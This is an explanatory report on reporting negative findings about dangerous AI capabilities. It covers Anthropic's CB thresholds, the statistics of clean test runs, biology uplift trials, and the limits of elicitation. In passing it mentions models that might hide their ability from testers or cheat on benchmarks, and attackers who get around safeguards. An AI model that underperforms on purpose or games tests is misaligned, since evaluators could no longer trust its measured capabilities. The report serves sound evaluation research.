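# How to report that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability without weakening later warnings

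## What is a negative finding about a dangerous capability?

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a new language model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", which is Anthropic's line for help with novel weapons.

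A negative finding is a report that testing did not show a model to have a given dangerous capability, or that testing placed the model below a stated threshold. The verdict on CB-2 is an example. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and their results.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause severe harm, such as guiding the making of a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. An impressive skill does not qualify by itself. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, whether a capability is dangerous depends on who is using the model. For example, a clear explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use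 to a person without centrifuges but may be more useful to a state that has them.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which quantifies the likelihood or severity of an outcome. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold when it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 when it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous report, so "below CB-2" may not mean the same thing in two system cards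 published some months apart.

Every such verdict also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget or extra training. Testers can never be sure they have drawn out all of that ability, so the model may be able to do more than a test shows.

### Four different claims

A reader can take a statement like Anthropic's in at least four ways. "Our tests found nothing" describes some tests. "The model is below the threshold" adds a judgment about a line that somebody chose. "The model cannot do this" is a much broader claim because it covers every user and every method of prompting. "The risk is low" is about conditions outside the model, including who has access to the model, what they want, and what other obstacles they face. Readers can easily move from one of these claims to the next, but each requires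 evidence that the previous one did not.

One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and also evade DNA synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic's threshold for even "low concern" was ten out of ten. On that test alone, a developer could truthfully report that it had found nothing of note. Anthropic nevertheless treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, partly because the model reached the company's thresholds on other virology tests. It also doubts that the DNA test's automatic grading reflects whether a design would work in a laboratory.

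A model can also be below a threshold and still help threat actors. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it placed that model below CB-2 too, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because CB-2 requires a model to replace scarce experts, not just save them a great deal of time.

"Cannot do this" is also ambiguous about which task the model cannot do. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the physical laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages. Someone who quotes only one of these studies will say either that AI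 did not help or that it helped a lot, depending on which study they quote.

Even if a model cannot help anyone invent a new weapon, the risk may not be low, because an attacker may use an existing one. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes biological misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. The people involved used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the biological cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, which had come closest to CB-2. CBS News reported that some of the users were scientists whose work with Claude "could support biological weapons development".

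A developer can also rate a risk as low when it believes the model has the dangerous capability. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons but rates the catastrophic risk from that ability as "low, but still not negligible". It bases this rating on filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who gets exemptions, and security against theft of the model. The rating holds only as long as these protections work.

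### Ability and refusal

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but different safeguards. When a Fable user asks for something that looks like an attack on a computer system, a classifier (a separate program that screens the conversation) flags the request, and on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyberattack ability, so Fable 5.1 scored almost exactly the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This is a fair description of the product, but it would be badly wrong about the underlying model, since Mythos 5.1 has the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released by then.

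Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. To interfere less with harmless work, Anthropic changed the earlier Claude Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That month, the same model could give a biologist an answer that the product had withheld in July. Safeguards can also be missing where people assume they are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not cover its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

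Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should therefore test and report on two versions of each model. The pre-mitigation version has no safeguards and refuses nothing, so testing it helps estimate what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards by clever prompting, further training or stealing the weights. The post-mitigation version is the one customers use, and testing it shows whether the safeguards work.

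The same researchers gave a small demonstration in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to pass the filters. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of the mild questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. GPT-4o complied with the dangerous requests half the time, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied less than 15% of the time.

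A developer that tested only refusals would have found o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro about equally safe, although o1 scored far higher on knowledge. o1 and GPT-4o would have looked similar on a test of knowledge alone, although one mostly refused to provide that knowledge and the other did not. These models are old now, and quiz questions are a crude measure of the ability to build anything, but testing only knowledge or only refusals can still hide such differences in newer models and with better tests.

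The difference also affects what a developer should do next. A developer whose model is capable but reliably refuses may be able to offer it through a controlled service, but should not publish the weights. If the model lacks the capability but complies with harmful requests, it may be safe to release today, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model. In its public statement on Llama 3.1, Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues complain that readers can't tell from this which version Meta tested.

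Anthropic's biological testing of Mythos 5.1 partly relied on an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which the company had removed the training to refuse. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

### Who issues these findings and who relies on them

Developers issue most negative findings. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and it publishes a system card with each release and periodic risk reports that cover all its models. Outside evaluators contribute some of the evidence. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, tested how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, but noted that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR (2026) has also reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report. In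 biology, SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes less consistent outside testing, in which evaluators' access varies by developer, companies often set the scope of the tests, and nothing obliges them to act on what the evaluators find.

Whoever reports that a model is below the threshold for a dangerous capability usually wants to sell the model. That is a reason to check the finding, but not to assume it is false.

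The developer uses a negative finding to decide which safeguards to apply. Regulators use it too. Anthropic, for example, also uses its testing framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Customers, journalists, legislators and other researchers read the finding as well. These readers need different claims, though they may all read the same two sentences of an executive summary. An engineer choosing safeguards can work with "below the threshold". A legislator wants to know whether the risk is low, and will probably take the finding as an answer even if the developer didn't give one. A researcher who hopes to repeat the work needs to know what the tests were.

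### Two kinds of error

A report about a dangerous capability can be wrong in two ways.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer warns of it** | Accurate warning | False alarm |
| **The developer reports a negative finding** | Missed capability | Accurate negative finding |

When a company misses a dangerous capability, it releases the model with weaker protection than the model needs, and nobody outside the company prepares. A false alarm also does harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter strict enough to stop all work on toxins would also stop research like that.

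Real models do not always fit clearly into one column of the table. Writing about its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said that thresholds set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but it was unclear whether they had passed it. Outsiders also cannot see which column a model belongs in. A disaster can reveal a missed capability, but no comparable event reveals a false alarm. If a developer warns, adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, nobody may have tried, or the model may never have had the ability. For this reason, people often use "false alarm" more loosely to mean any warning that is not followed by the feared event, even if the developer was right about the capability.

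Threshold verdicts may err toward missing dangerous capabilities. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason. A developer needs evidence that a model can help with nearly the whole path to a novel weapon to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, and no one can ethically test the whole path. But one missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold.

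Anthropic's assessment of political manipulation shows how hard it can be to conclude that a model has a dangerous capability. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Those objections are reasonable, but it is unclear whether a low score against the same simulated people would also have been judged inconclusive.

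In biology, Anthropic partly makes up for the lean. It judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 but still gave it wider safeguards than its weaker models have. These safeguards reduce the harm if the verdict is wrong, but they don't change the verdict, which is the part that people quote.

### How a negative finding can damage later warnings

The most obvious way a negative finding can weaken later warnings is by proving wrong. If someone shows next year that a model had an ability its developer had reported as absent, the developer will have a known error on its record when it makes later statements, including warnings. Much of the damage depends on the wording, because the discovery would disprove "The model cannot do this" but not necessarily "Our tests did not show this."

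An accurate finding can also do harm if people quote it as proof that the worry was misplaced. If Anthropic warns in 2027 that a new model has crossed CB-2, an opponent of new rules could cite the September 2026 card and say that the company was talking about catastrophe then too, and that its model fell short. Anthropic could correctly reply that it had reported only that one model was below one threshold on that month's tests, and had not called the danger imaginary, but this reply is much longer than the accusation.

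Repeating a negative finding can gradually lead readers to overlook its qualifications. Anthropic reached the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2, for Mythos 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. In November it again did not treat CB-2 as triggered for Mythos 5.2, but the qualifications had not stayed the same. In June Anthropic called the verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", while in its September summary it reported only "some uncertainty". A reader who stopped at "not CB-2" would have missed the difference.

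In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, agreed with the November verdict but asked what kind of higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, an outsider cannot tell a model just under the line from one far below it. If every card includes the same hedge, readers learn nothing from it, and when a developer writes that it can no longer rule the capability out, they may mistake the sentence for another variation on the usual paragraph. This resembles warning fatigue, in which people may respond less after many warnings, except that here the repeated message is a reassurance.

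Avoiding one of these dangers can make another more likely. A developer that is afraid of being proved wrong will add qualifications, but people will learn to skip them if they are the same on every card. If it instead writes a short, unqualified statement so that people will read it, the statement will be easier to quote against it later and harder to defend if the model turns out to be more capable than the tests showed.

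## How much can a clean test result prove?

Suppose testers give a model a dangerous task ten times, and it fails every time. A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. Ten failures therefore put a likely upper limit on the model's success rate, but they cannot show that it lacks the ability.

To find that limit, let p be the model's true success rate and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the odds of the next, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance gets smaller as p gets larger. By convention, testers look for the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

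p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true success rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians often approximate the bound as 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

The table gives the bound for three test sizes. The last two columns are for a model whose success rate equals the bound.

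| Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound | Shortcut (3/n) | Chance that one person succeeds at least once in 100 attempts | Expected successes if 1,000 people make 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | almost 100% | 2,589 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 95% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 26% | 30 |

Ten clean trials show little more than that the model usually fails. A hundred are stronger evidence, but a persistent person might still be almost certain to succeed eventually. Even a thousand clean trials are consistent with up to about 30 successes if a thousand people try ten times each. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number may well be zero.

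Those 30 successes matter more if an attacker can recognise them. Someone attacking a computer system can try a thousand exploits and see at once which ones work, but someone with no training who collects a thousand virology protocols may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether even one is right. A 0.3% success rate is therefore more worrying in a cyber test than in most biology tests.

A developer can also start from the rate it wants to rule out and calculate how many trials it needs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that gave a harmful answer to one request in a thousand would complete AdvBench without a failure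 59% of the time.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal one-sided test. The developer names a threshold success rate and assumes that the model is at or above it. The developer may drop that assumption only if the model succeeded so rarely that the result would be unlikely at the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on whoever says the capability is absent. The paper also describes a sequential version, in which testers check the evidence as it comes in and stop once they have enough. When the capability is absent, this version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

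Testers who check for many capabilities need a stricter standard for each. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities and each test has a 5% chance of missing one, the chance of at least one false all-clear is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out, divides the permitted 5% by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, this raises the number of clean trials needed to rule out a 1% rate for each capability from 299 to 528.

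Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered, meaning that they had too little data for the thresholds their policy claims implied. For example, fifty clean trials only rule out success rates above about 6%. A developer that runs fifty clean trials and then writes as if it had ruled out a success rate of one in a thousand is making a claim that no result from that test could support.

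### How far should a clean result change a belief?

Readers need a likelihood ratio to work out how much a clean result should change their minds, because the upper bound doesn't measure this. The ratio is the chance of a clean result if the model is dangerous, divided by the chance of a clean result if the model is acceptable. If the ratio is 1, the result is no evidence either way. If it is 0.1, readers should cut their odds that the model is dangerous to a tenth of what they were.

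Kaur calculates this ratio for red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The calculation compares a higher harm rate, a, with a lower one, b. After n clean trials the likelihood ratio is:

((1 − a) / (1 − b))^n

Kaur usually sets b at half of a, because a 50% reduction in harm is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run through AdvBench's 520 prompts gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the chance of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run gives a ratio of about 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. A clean run can therefore provide strong evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one.

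Solving for n gives the number of clean trials that bring the ratio down to a target t:

n ≥ ln t / ln((1 − a) / (1 − b)), or roughly −ln t / (a − b)

With rates of 1% and 0.5%, halving the odds takes 138 prompts, and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. If both rates are ten times lower, the test must be about ten times larger. The figure of 299 is the number of prompts at which a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result. It does not come from this formula, because it involves no second rate.

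The right target ratio depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. This regulator needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching it takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, which is feasible, and 92,097 if the higher rate is 0.01%.

If the rates are low enough, no practical test can provide much evidence. Kaur assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that many prompts, even a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The 100,000 is a round number, and a developer that could run ten times as many prompts would lower the rate threshold tenfold. Kaur doesn't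 claim that biological or chemical harms are this rare, because hardly anyone has measured their rates.

AdvBench and similar suites count harmful answers, so they measure a model's tendency to refuse at least as much as its ability. The same arithmetic applies to a test of ability, which counts successes instead. But extremely low rates are probably less common in ability tests, because a model that can do something will usually succeed more than once in 100,000 tries if the testers ask in the right way.

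### Better tests and larger tests

The formula depends on how differently dangerous and acceptable models behave on the test. Suppose a team of experts, given a few days, would get a dangerous model to succeed 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence if the harm rate were 0.1% for a dangerous model and 0.05% for an acceptable one.

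A failed attempt can be weak evidence even if the experts have a high success rate against dangerous models. If they would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt gives a ratio of only 0.67. Five failures in a row would provide less evidence than one failure by the first team. These percentages are Kaur's hypothetical examples.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) analysed the biological tests of eight AI developers for the research group Epoch AI. They argue that a low score on a biology quiz is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. A model that could guide someone through making a virus should be able to answer questions about virology, so a model that can't is unlikely to be much help. For a few years, these quizzes gave developers a cheap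 way to rule out dangerous biological capabilities, but models now beat experts on most of them. Negative findings in biology must therefore rely on harder and more expensive tests, and it is less certain how well those tests distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

To find out how well a procedure discriminates, testers need a positive control, a model that they know has the capability. If the procedure usually reveals the capability in that model, then failing to find it in a new model is evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a red team found nothing because the model lacks the capability or because the team was not very good at finding it. Even with that number, readers have to assume that the new model does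 not hide its ability better than the control does.

### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. Statisticians estimate the resulting loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean run would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

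Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reported harmful results on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card didn't report how many of those answers were harmful. That number matters because users receive individual answers.

Trials are easiest to overcount in expert red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages all follow one line of attack. A second trial requires starting over, preferably with a different expert. "A hundred attempts" in a system card could therefore mean anything from one trial to a hundred.

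Trials may also share a flaw. If a model lacks a necessary software tool in one run, it probably lacks it in all of them. A thousand failures then provide no more evidence about its ability than one would, even though they make the bound smaller.

The trials must also resemble the situation the claim is about. In Anthropic's DNA design test, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. The model may succeed every time with an easy pathogen and never with the other nine, so the result does not mean it has a 10% chance with any pathogen. An attacker can choose the easy one. A clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on what happens with a different set unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that they had little in common. This comparison is inconclusive because the benchmarks imitate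 attackers and most users are not attackers, but researchers have no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no help"

An uplift trial measures what people can do with and without an AI model. Researchers usually report a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as theirs if AI made no difference. If the p-value is below 5%, they call the difference statistically significant. If it is higher, readers can't tell from the p-value whether AI did not help or the trial was too small to show that it did.

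A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose 5% of people complete a task without AI and 10% complete it with AI. A trial with 50 people in each group would miss this doubling most of the time. A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value here, because it gives the range of effects compatible with the data. If the interval runs from a somewhat lower success rate with AI to three times the rate without it, the trial has not shown that AI is useless.

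In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether chatbots from the summer of 2023 helped people plan a biological attack. Of the twelve main teams of three people, four had only the internet, and eight could also use one of two unnamed language models. Each team spent seven weeks writing a plan for a fictional group, such as a doomsday cult, and experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The plans from teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

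The individual team scores in the report imply a 95% interval for the effect of AI access from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The teams without AI averaged 3.5 points, where a 3 means "significant flaws" and a 4 means "multiple flaws". The study therefore could not rule out that AI improved the plans by most of a grade. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the study partly measured refusal. Team members' skills seemed to matter more than access to AI, which makes an effect of AI hard to detect with so few teams.

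Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning such an attack "lies beyond the existing capability frontier" of language models. No team, with or without AI, produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory, and this is better evidence for their conclusion than the comparison between the groups. It suggests that chatbots had not made planning an attack easy in 2023, though they may still have helped a little.

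OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out a week later. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4. The biologists with access used a special version that did not refuse. Everyone answered questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, and experts scored the answers out of ten. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. The text gives no confidence intervals for these differences, but OpenAI acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects.

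None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, which would have made the correction unnecessary. The correction normally guards against overclaiming, but here it made a reassuring conclusion easier to reach. The study started from the assumption that AI gives no help, so the correction made it harder to declare the help real. It has the opposite effect when Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use it, making it harder to declare a capability absent. OpenAI recognised the problem in its own study, and wrote that missing a real risk could be much worse than a false alarm.

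Other people's descriptions of the two studies left out much of this. Walsh (2024), discussing the limitations of such research in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the RAND report's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state actors. A study of twelve teams writing plans could not establish that claim about real-world risk. The news site DailyAI called it "comforting" that no team had a workable plan, but also quoted Mouton's warning that future models might close the gap. The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* presented an improvement that was not statistically significant as no improvement.

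The Decoder, a technology news site, kept closer to the source and repeated OpenAI's own phrase, "at most a mild uplift". But even "at most" is too strong, because a study that can detect only very large effects has not shown that the true effect is no more than mild. "We measured a mild uplift, and cannot rule out a larger one" would have been more accurate.

To claim that AI gives little help, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose limits based on the smallest effect that would matter. The data rule out effects of that size or larger if the confidence interval stays inside those limits. For a safety claim, only the upper limit matters, because AI that makes attackers worse does not endanger the public.

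Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence tests for uplift trials that find no significant difference. They also recommend making trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement. Neither practice is common, and economics has the same problem. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, re-examined 135 claims of no effect from 81 articles in leading economics journals and found that 37% to 63% of the estimates behind them failed equivalence tests.

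Choosing the limit is the hard part. A developer that chooses it after seeing the results can pick one that its model stays under. If it chooses beforehand, it has to say publicly how much help to a would-be attacker it considers tolerable, which companies will be reluctant to do.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Both studies from January 2024 tested planning and knowledge, but someone who wants to make a virus also has to work in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well 153 people with little or no laboratory experience could do such work. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, gave participants eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,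 without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, which used harmless materials but resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

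The interval is wide because few people succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and they recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers had followed standard practice in choosing the sample size, but the trial was still underpowered because the tasks were harder than they had expected.

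Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They built this model after the trial, so the estimate deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance, but it gives a better idea of what probably happened than "no significant difference" does.

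Hong and colleagues' summary says that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work, but were associated with a modest benefit. The modest benefit is a fair reading of the evidence, but whether the models "did not substantially increase" completion depends on what counts as substantial, since the main result is compatible with a rise from 6.6% to about 17%. Active Site's announcement, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is more careful. It says that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, then immediately reports a positive trend.

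The trial comfortably rules out an effect as large as the fivefold limit that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but it does not rule out a doubling. There is some evidence about which limit matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Once the forecasters knew the actual result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. So the trial was useful even though it could not show that AI gave no help.

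It is less clear how far the result applies outside the trial. Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, but might also have more than eight weeks and more skill with AI. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although models can suggest what went wrong in an experiment from photographs. That author still thinks the trial showed that the risk was lower than most experts had assumed from quiz scores. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

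The result also went out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after it ended. By then, a developer could not cite the trial as direct evidence about the model it was about to release. The METR author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the faster tests done for each release are reliable.

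Results can also differ widely between tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved problems on a computer. AI multiplied their odds of being right by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because AI can help much more with written problems than with practical difficulties such as keeping cells alive.

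Less than two years after publishing the study by Mouton and colleagues, RAND published a paper with very different conclusions. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security, and that experts have overrated the hands-on knowledge an attacker needs. The models had improved greatly in the meantime, so the later paper does not prove the earlier one wrong about 2023. But someone who remembers only that "RAND found that AI doesn't help" will see a reversal. The date and the models tested are part of the finding, but they are usually the first details people leave out.

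### A negative finding with a size

A negative finding is more useful if it includes the size of the effect. Suppose an experiment tests whether a chatbot can change people's views on a new tax by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations. After two months, opinion has moved by 1 point on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2. When the same chatbot argues openly, opinion moves by 20 points.

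The 20 points would serve as a positive control. They would show that people could change their minds about the tax and that the researchers could measure the change, so the small covert effect would probably not be due to an insensitive test. Readers could also decide whether an effect of 1 or 2 points matters. One point is very little for a single user, but it might be worrying if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users had the same effect before a close election.

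The finding would also apply only to one covert method, one tax and two months. If another chatbot later covertly shifted opinion by ten points over a year, that would not prove the first result wrong.

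## What if the testers failed to draw out what the model can do?

A model's success rate on a task depends on the instructions, tools, time and memory that testers give it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

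In the puzzle games, more runs with the standard harness would have reduced the sampling error around 62.7% but would not have moved the estimate toward 99.9%. The same thing can happen in a test of a dangerous capability.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a minimum for a model's ability but not a maximum. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails with particular prompts, tools and budgets might succeed with a different combination. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best combination.

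*Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that if a paper doesn't detail how testers elicited the model's abilities, its statement about what the model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

A test result is not always a reliable minimum for what a model can do, because the model may have cheated or its success on a benchmark may not carry over to messier work. A model can also fail because the test is flawed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, once misconfigured a cyber test so that it was impossible to solve, which means that failing it would have revealed nothing about a model's ability.

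Taken to its limit, the argument would stop anyone from saying that any model lacks any ability. It would apply even to the language models of 2019, which struggled to write a coherent page. Gaps in testing create uncertainty, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, they "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists". Barnett and Thiergart also accept that testers worried about misuse need to consider only what people could get out of a model, which may be less than its full potential. So for misuse, the practical question is whether an attacker could draw out more than the testers did.

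### Why scores come out too low

Poor prompts and missing tools have caused some of the largest known underestimates of what models can do. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, and GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. Barnett and Thiergart report that the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt, and 100% when allowed several, after Google's Project Naptime gave it a better scaffold, meaning software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. Meta had treated its results as evidence that models lacked dangerous cyber abilities. That conclusion was probably right at the time, but the tests did not support it.

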